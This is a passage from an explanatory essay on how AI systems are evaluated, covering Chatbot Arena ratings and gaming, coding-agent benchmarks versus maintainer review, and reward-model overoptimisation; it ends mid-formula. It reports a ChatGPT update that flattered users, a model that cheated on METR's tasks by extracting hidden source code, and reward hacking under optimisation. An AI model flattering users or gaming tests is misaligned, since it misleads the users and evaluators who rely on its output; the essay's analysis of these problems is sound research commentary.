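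Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine benchmarks and has a similar loophole. Out of 100 points, the index gives up to 10 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would get 5 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right. Most users would surely prefer the model that answered.

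Developers could also train models on the published questions. In the October results, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that this was widespread. But keeping questions private doesn't prevent developers from tuning how often a model refuses, since they only need to know the scoring rule to do that.

An evaluator can make such tuning less effective by varying the stated penalty from question to question. Kalai and colleagues say the thresholds could even be random. In the example of the model with 100 answers, suppose the three penalties are equally common at every level of confidence. The best fixed policy, which is to answer only when 95 per cent sure, would average 31 points per 100 questions. A model that adjusted to each penalty would average 40, and one that always refused would get 0.

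## Chatbots ranked by the preferences of their users

A factual test needs questions with known answers, but much of what people ask a chatbot has none. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, instead asks users which of two answers to their own questions they prefer. Developers, investors and journalists follow its rankings closely. In April 2025, however, it emerged that Meta had released a different model from the one Arena voters had ranked second. The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in trials.

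### From votes to ratings

Anyone can visit the Chatbot Arena site, type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to score answers by the same standard. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

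A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, ξ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Under this model, odds multiply, so if A wins three times for every loss to B, and B wins three times for every loss to C, A should win nine times for every loss to C, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

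The published ratings, *R*, use a scale familiar from chess. On this scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings, gives the ratings for the last week of November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.8 was thirtieth with 1,482. The 45-point difference gives Carbon a 1/(1 + 10^(−45/400)) = 1/1.77, or 56 per cent, chance of beating Claude Opus 4.8, which is a fairly slight preference for models 29 places apart.

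### What a vote leaves out

Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether either was good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a voter who sees answers of quality *q*_A and *q*_B, rejects both if neither reaches a threshold *r*, and otherwise picks the better one. A ranking built from the choices between A and B therefore contains almost no information about *r*.

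Users' threshold for an acceptable answer seems to have risen. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters, identified imperfectly by their internet addresses, became stricter over time, and people who joined later were stricter from their first vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in a pair won a steady share of the votes that chose a winner. A developer who tracked only how often users rejected the answers would have thought that an unchanged model was getting worse.

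A single rating also averages over very different questions. In a small test that used another language model as the judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 97 per cent of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53 per cent of prompts about films. The ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be researchers and hobbyists, and acknowledged that their study covered helpfulness but not safety.

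Voters also do not have to check whether an answer is true. To see how much this mattered, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to rejudge a sample of 160 battles, using a search engine to check the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. The voters agreed with the students in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79 to 90 per cent. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

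In that sample, GPT-4-Turbo won 81 per cent of its battles against the much weaker Llama-2-13B according to the voters, and 87 and 89 per cent according to the two experts. On the rating scale, that is a lead of about 250 points by the voters' judgments and 330 to 370 by the experts'. The voters' mistakes narrowed the gap between the two models but did not change which one ranked higher.

When models are closer together, overlooked errors could reverse their order. For example, model A might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and model B 70, with their mistakes falling independently. Voters who notice no difference in accuracy might choose B 60 per cent of the time because they prefer its style. Exactly one model would be right on 34 of the questions. If voters noticed the error in half of those cases and voted for the correct answer, A would win 47 of the 100 votes. A would need voters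 to notice about three-quarters of these errors to win a majority.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick at the start of April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta claimed an Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. People who tried the released model found it less impressive, and on 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd once the Arena had tested it.

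In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was updating its own policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations". Users also reported uneven quality, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed on services that had not yet set the model up properly. That may have been true, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised a rating that belonged to a different version.

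Whether this was gaming depends on what the rating was for. If the goal is to please Arena voters, tuning a model to please them serves that goal. But anyone who used the rating to choose a model to download was misinformed, because the rated model was not the one they could download.

The fall to 32nd was less dramatic than it looks. The Decoder noted that the ratings often differed only marginally, and that Qwen 2.5, an older model, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at the time on an index of capability tests, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

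The Arena also offers a ranking with "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The simplest way is to add a term for the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the program estimates how many points extra length is worth, regardless of which model wrote the answer. If 300 extra words are worth 20 points, a model that always writes 300 more words than its opponents loses 20 points from its rating.

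With style control on, the experimental Maverick dropped from second to fifth. The released version ranked 32nd, so the tuning probably changed more than length and layout, although rank is a crude measure when ratings are close. Style control cannot correct for features it doesn't count, such as compliments. It can also overcorrect by penalizing answers that are longer because they are more complete.

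### The best of 27 private variants

Meta had tested many more versions than the two that became public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models. They also collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate, since a model can misidentify its maker. A developer could test several variants and publish only the one with the best score. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose that they had submitted some of them.

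Even if all 27 variants are equally good, the one with the best score will be overrated by an average of 2.0 standard errors, assuming independent normal errors. Against well-matched opponents, the standard error after *n* votes is about 2/√*n* in the units of ξ, and one unit equals 400/ln 10, or 174 points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is therefore 174 × 2/√3,000 = 6.3 points, so the top-scoring variant will appear, on average, about 13 points better than it is.

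LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of the gain, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This reasoning is sound. If the chosen variant receives another 3,000 votes after its release and the Arena pools them all, the expected gain is halved.

Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect. Their paper reports its simulation result as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The size of these figures depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, so they are not estimates of luck alone.

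A model that leads another by 11 points beats it 51.6 per cent of the time, an advantage no user would notice. But in the November 2026 table, 11 points separated third place from tenth. Singh and colleagues are therefore right that the error can move a model up several places, even though LMArena is right that it is small.

In its own trial, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B, which received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't indicate a real difference. But a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

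Variants in practice are not identical. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note defending the Arena, argues that some variants really are better and that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find them. If the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner will score about 42 points above the average variant, and 38 of those points will reflect a lasting preference among voters rather than luck. New votes remove the luck but not the selection for whatever pleases voters, so a variant that won because it praises people more will still lead.

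The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old one was unclear. Neither side disputes that Meta tested privately. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* quotes LMArena as saying, "We helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4". When a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena now plans to label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

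### Training on what voters ask

Developers also receive data from the battles their models take part in, and some models appear far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 per cent.

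LMArena complained that the paper undercounted open models, whose share LMArena gave as 40.9 per cent. But Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, and including these brings their total to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a sensible way to run a free website, but it also gives the leading developers more examples of what voters ask.

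Those examples are useful because users repeat prompts. About 7 per cent of the prompts that Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix, which was 0, 30 or 70 per cent. They then had GPT-4o compare the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

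| Arena data in the training mix | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena rightly replied that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and no human voters, so the experiment does not show that a model's Arena rating would rise by a comparable amount. The experiment is still a useful controlled test of whether preferred answers come from more knowledgeable models, because only the training data differed between the copies. The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. Testing whether people's votes are equally detached from accuracy would require human judges and a check of the facts in each answer.

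Singh and colleagues also raised a problem with old ratings. The Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English had grown from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the Arena early keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. LMArena agreed to mark retired models more clearly.

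### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

Users' approval can also mislead a developer when no leaderboard is involved. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become far too flattering and agreeable. For example, it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In May 2025, OpenAI explained what had happened in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In training the new version, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the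 flattery came from these ratings.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide a launch specifically measured flattery. OpenAI launched the model based on the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

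Both verdicts could have been accurate, because users were rating single answers, where a compliment is pleasant, while the testers were judging how the model behaved in general. Asking the trial users again after a few weeks, or checking whether the model still corrected people who were plainly mistaken, would have shown whether the users' approval was likely to last.

### Where users are the best judges

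Users' votes can still be a good measure of whether a chatbot satisfies its users, which is a legitimate aim for a product that people choose to use. Someone who asks for a wedding speech is the best authority on whether they like it, and no answer key could replace their judgement. Even the experts who rechecked the Arena's battles disagreed with each other in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, mostly because the question had no single right answer, according to Chiang and colleagues.

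The Arena also draws its questions from its visitors, so a developer cannot simply memorise the test. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 groups by topic, including poetry, coding and medical queries, and the largest group held only 1 per cent of them. Some prompts are repeated, so the questions are less fresh than they appear, but a published list is much easier to train on.

Arena votes are better evidence of satisfaction than the student ratings at Bocconi. Arena voters compare two answers to the same question without knowing which models wrote them, while students rate one professor after a whole term and have no second version of the course to compare. Neither students nor voters can easily judge what they don't yet know. A novelist looking for plot ideas can safely follow the Arena's ranking, but a nurse checking a drug dose needs someone to have verified the answers.

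Experienced users don't always agree with the ranking either. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious when a Gemini model came first by a wide margin but did worse than he expected when he used it. At about the same time, he found Claude 3.5 one of the best models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower. He is only one user, and if his questions are unlike most visitors' questions, both he and the ranking could be right.

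### The Arena in late 2026

The research project is now a company called Arena, which reports tens of millions of monthly visitors. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says investors had valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million to $100 million between January and June. Since September 2025 it has sold AI developers detailed analyses of how their models perform with users. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore also be its customers, which is a good reason to publish the rules on private testing and retired models.

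At the end of November, Google's models held the first three places in the general ranking, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth. According to ITHome, differences within the margin of error count as ties. The order also changes with the task. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in the general ranking but fourth for building web pages. Claude Fable 5.2 led the web page ranking and was eighth in the general one.

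Carbon had also come first on the main score of AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1, which got the most answers right on that test, was ninth in the Arena. Carbon's first place in both rankings is only a single match, so it is weak evidence that voters reward accuracy.

Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News reports that several OpenAI models lead the preliminary results, although none is in the general top ten. If users' votes decide this ranking too, it will depend on how often users notice false claims, which are harder to spot when a model has worked on a long task and the user sees only its report.

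## Coding agents judged by automated tests and by project maintainers

A coding agent is an AI program that changes software on its own, given a description of the change. Benchmarks for coding agents rely mostly on automated tests because anyone can run a program and see whether it works, whereas Chatbot Arena relies on users' votes because many prompts have no right answer. A project's maintainers, who decide what code to accept and have to look after it for years, reject much of what passes the automated tests, and the tests also fail some correct work.

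### How SWE-bench Verified marks a repair

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding agents, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began as an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature, on the code-sharing website GitHub. A developer then fixed it with a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject.

The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen (OpenAI, 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second passes on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the agent has not broken anything those tests cover. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

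One of the problems concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames ending in a line break. A test can submit such a name and check that Django refuses it. Fixing this takes only a tiny change to an existing rule. An agent that added forty lines of new checks instead could pass the test, but a maintainer would probably send the change back.

Maintainers may also require things the issue doesn't mention. Suppose a change removes unnecessary fields from a program's output. A functional test checks that the fields are gone, while a maintainer also wants older software that reads the output to keep working. In experiments with *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark that tests such requirements separately, many repairs passed the functional tests but violated a requirement drawn from code review.

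### METR's blind review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured this disagreement in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for the benchmark. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed.

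METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An adjusted rate of 100 per cent means that an agent's changes were accepted as often as the human-written ones. An agent with a raw acceptance rate of 34 per cent gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

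After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 34.9 points before it. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues, and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

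Without the human changes for comparison, an evaluator would have blamed the agents for all 35 points. But dividing by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human changes, is right only if maintainers reject about a third of good changes more or less at random, and at the same rate whoever wrote them. The maintainers rated the human changes as, on average, 90 per cent of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the rejections must have been close calls, which gives the first assumption some support. If maintainers recognised some of the human changes, however, the 68 per cent is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

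The baseline also comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the baseline's uncertainty. With sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 24.2 points.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but did not properly fix the issue. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. The rest had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus produced many more changes than its predecessor that passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality.

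GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The effect on its ranking shows up in METR's estimates of each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
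| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length. The large drop for every newer model is therefore more reliable than the order of the models in the second column.

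A model that gets a low score from maintainers may still be able to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Giving GPT-5 the reviewer's comments and asking for a second draft would test this. If the second draft were acceptable, the model would have lacked information about what the maintainers wanted rather than skill.

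METR helped the agents by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally demand, and by removing leftover debugging files from the agents' changes. But the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on. The gap varied from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

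### Harder marking for newer models

The newest model METR tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and coding agents have improved quickly since. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested later models on 150 tasks that maintainers had written for their own projects. The maintainers listed faults that would stop them from merging a change, called *blockers*, and lesser faults that would only lower its score. A change with any blocker scores zero.

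Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. These figures imply about 87 per cent on the easiest 50, so how good the model looks depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator reports.

One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, and no test of the program's present behaviour could have caught it.

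FrontierCode is evidence that agents in 2026 still wrote working code that maintainers would refuse. It is weaker evidence of how far agents trailed human developers, because Lu and colleagues report no human scores, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the first revision "Not enough info".

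### Merged code can still be wrong

Maintainers' decisions are also a proxy for quality. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five projects in the first half of 2025, where maintainers merged 41 per cent of agents' pull requests and 80 per cent of people's. Once a reviewer had approved a change, the rates were 95 and 96 per cent. Among changes without an approval, maintainers merged 12 per cent of agents' and 61 per cent of people's. If agents' unapproved changes had been merged as often as people's, agents' overall rate would have been about 73 per cent. Much of the gap may therefore reflect whom a project trusts to skip formal review, rather than the quality of the code.

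*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 cases inspected by hand, warns that a rejection may have more to do with a project's workflow than with the agent, and that a merge may depend heavily on a person's repairs to the agent's work.

Maintainers also merge changes that do not work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 merged changes that agents said would make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the gain, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. For 17 of the 28 changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the change worked. FrontierCode avoids this problem by running the agent's own tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

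In a larger sample of 6,774 merged pull requests by agents, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human merges in the same projects. If 10 per cent of human merges needed a fix, about 15 per cent of agent merges would. This difference, which a count of merges would not show, is modest, and the same agent wrote most of the fixes.

### Tests that reject correct code

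Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now rates the benchmark "Flawed", mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

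The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a problem from the code checker Pylint, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests check for things that aren't in the problem description. One problem describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three bugs.

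An agent can still pass such tests if its model saw the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning referred to the later version of Django that introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of original fixes. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but this second finding also casts doubt on the results its models passed.

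OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check too little and let incomplete fixes through. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. Since solving every sound task would yield only about 70 per cent, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks.

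### One wrongly rejected issue in 27

METR's results seem to conflict with the first of these audits, in which OpenAI found faulty tests in well over half of the problems it examined. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. Maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of those issues.

The two figures answer different questions. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, and only among problems that a strong model often failed. METR counted rejected solutions that were in fact acceptable, and most of what a weaker model gets wrong is simply wrong. Suppose the tests for 82 of the 500 problems reject every correct solution:

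| | Model that is right on 50% of problems | Model that is right on 90% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems failed by the tests | 291 | 124 |
| Of these, correct solutions | 41 (14%) | 74 (60%) |

METR's maintainers also demanded more than correct code, accepting only about 39 per cent of the changes that had passed the tests. The first model's 291 failed changes included 41 correct solutions. If the maintainers accepted those at the same rate, they would accept 16, or 5.5 per cent of the failed changes, which is close to the one in 27 (3.7 per cent) in METR's sample. That sample was also small and not random, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

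So both findings can be right, and METR's assumption was reasonable for the models it studied. The assumption would be riskier for the best models of 2026, because as a model makes fewer real mistakes, bad tests cause a larger share of its failures.

### Three time horizons for one model

An evaluator also has to decide what to do when an agent gets the right result in a forbidden way. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

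METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same work by the same model can get very different scores depending on how cheating is counted. If an agent solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30 per cent when cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent when the four tasks are left out and 70 per cent when cheating counts as success. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, so the scoring of a few long tasks can change it a great deal.

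METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants the work done within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have completed the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, because finding an answer in a hidden file shows little about whether the agent could solve the problem. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

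METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Other evaluators try to prevent cheating or penalise it. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gives zero to any attempt that exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online. Epoch AI cuts off internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Prevention is better where it works, because the evaluator then sees what the agent does without the shortcut.

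### A company that doubled its pull requests

Companies use similar measures to judge human developers who work with AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers set a goal of doubling their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

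The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using it, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

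The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. A simple model estimates the average gain since adoption, which is lower than the gain by the end of the period, at 42 per cent. Two methods designed for people who adopt at different times estimate it at 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

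There is good evidence that developers did not split each change in two, which would have been the simplest way to game the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the increase began when individual developers took up AI, not when the target was announced. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show that the code was worth twice as much, especially as wordy code was one of the faults that METR's maintainers could mark down.

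Reviewers came under pressure because their numbers grew by half while the company's pull requests tripled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, of which about 65 had a written human comment, up from 39, and 245 had none, up from 61. AI reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests.

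Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. These results suggest that sudden failures were not a major problem, but they don't measure how hard the code is to maintain. Some defects may also take longer to find because fewer people read the code. A chief technology officer who looked only at merged pull requests would see a success and miss that reviewers had twice as much work.

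He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also found that adoption raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in the company's older code, which was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older code may help explain why an earlier trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19 per cent.

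### More code, few more users

A pull request is only a step towards software that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that work alone. Adopting all of them had these estimated effects:

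| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An evaluator could therefore report a gain of 1,630 per cent or 30 per cent for the same developers. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25.

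To see what that implies, take a single stage in which code, *X*, and human effort, *H*, have equal weight and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

output = ((*X*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Writing code faster adds very little output once people are the bottleneck, as the reviewers were at He and colleagues' company.

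The number of releases could understate the gain, however. There were 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, so each release contained about twice as many commits as before and may be better as a result. Demirer and colleagues could not measure quality directly, so they looked at whether people used the software. Across four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, they found that the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four.

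The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. Demirer and colleagues also cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or just undiscovered. Following the same apps for longer would help, since good ones should gain users as people find them.

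## AI systems trained on one reward and judged by another

Developers use scores to build AI models as well as to rank them. To train a chatbot, they may ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a proxy for the people who made the comparisons. Experiments and theory both suggest that training the chatbot to raise its score usually improves the answers at first, but can make them worse if the training continues too long.

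### Gold scores and proxy scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both scores during optimisation. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

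The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* describes how far optimisation has gone by measuring how much the new model's answers differ from those of the starting model. Dividing an answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model gives a ratio, and the KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the new model's answers. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave an eighth of the time, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.08.

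The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The KL divergence is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, Gao and colleagues found that:

gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

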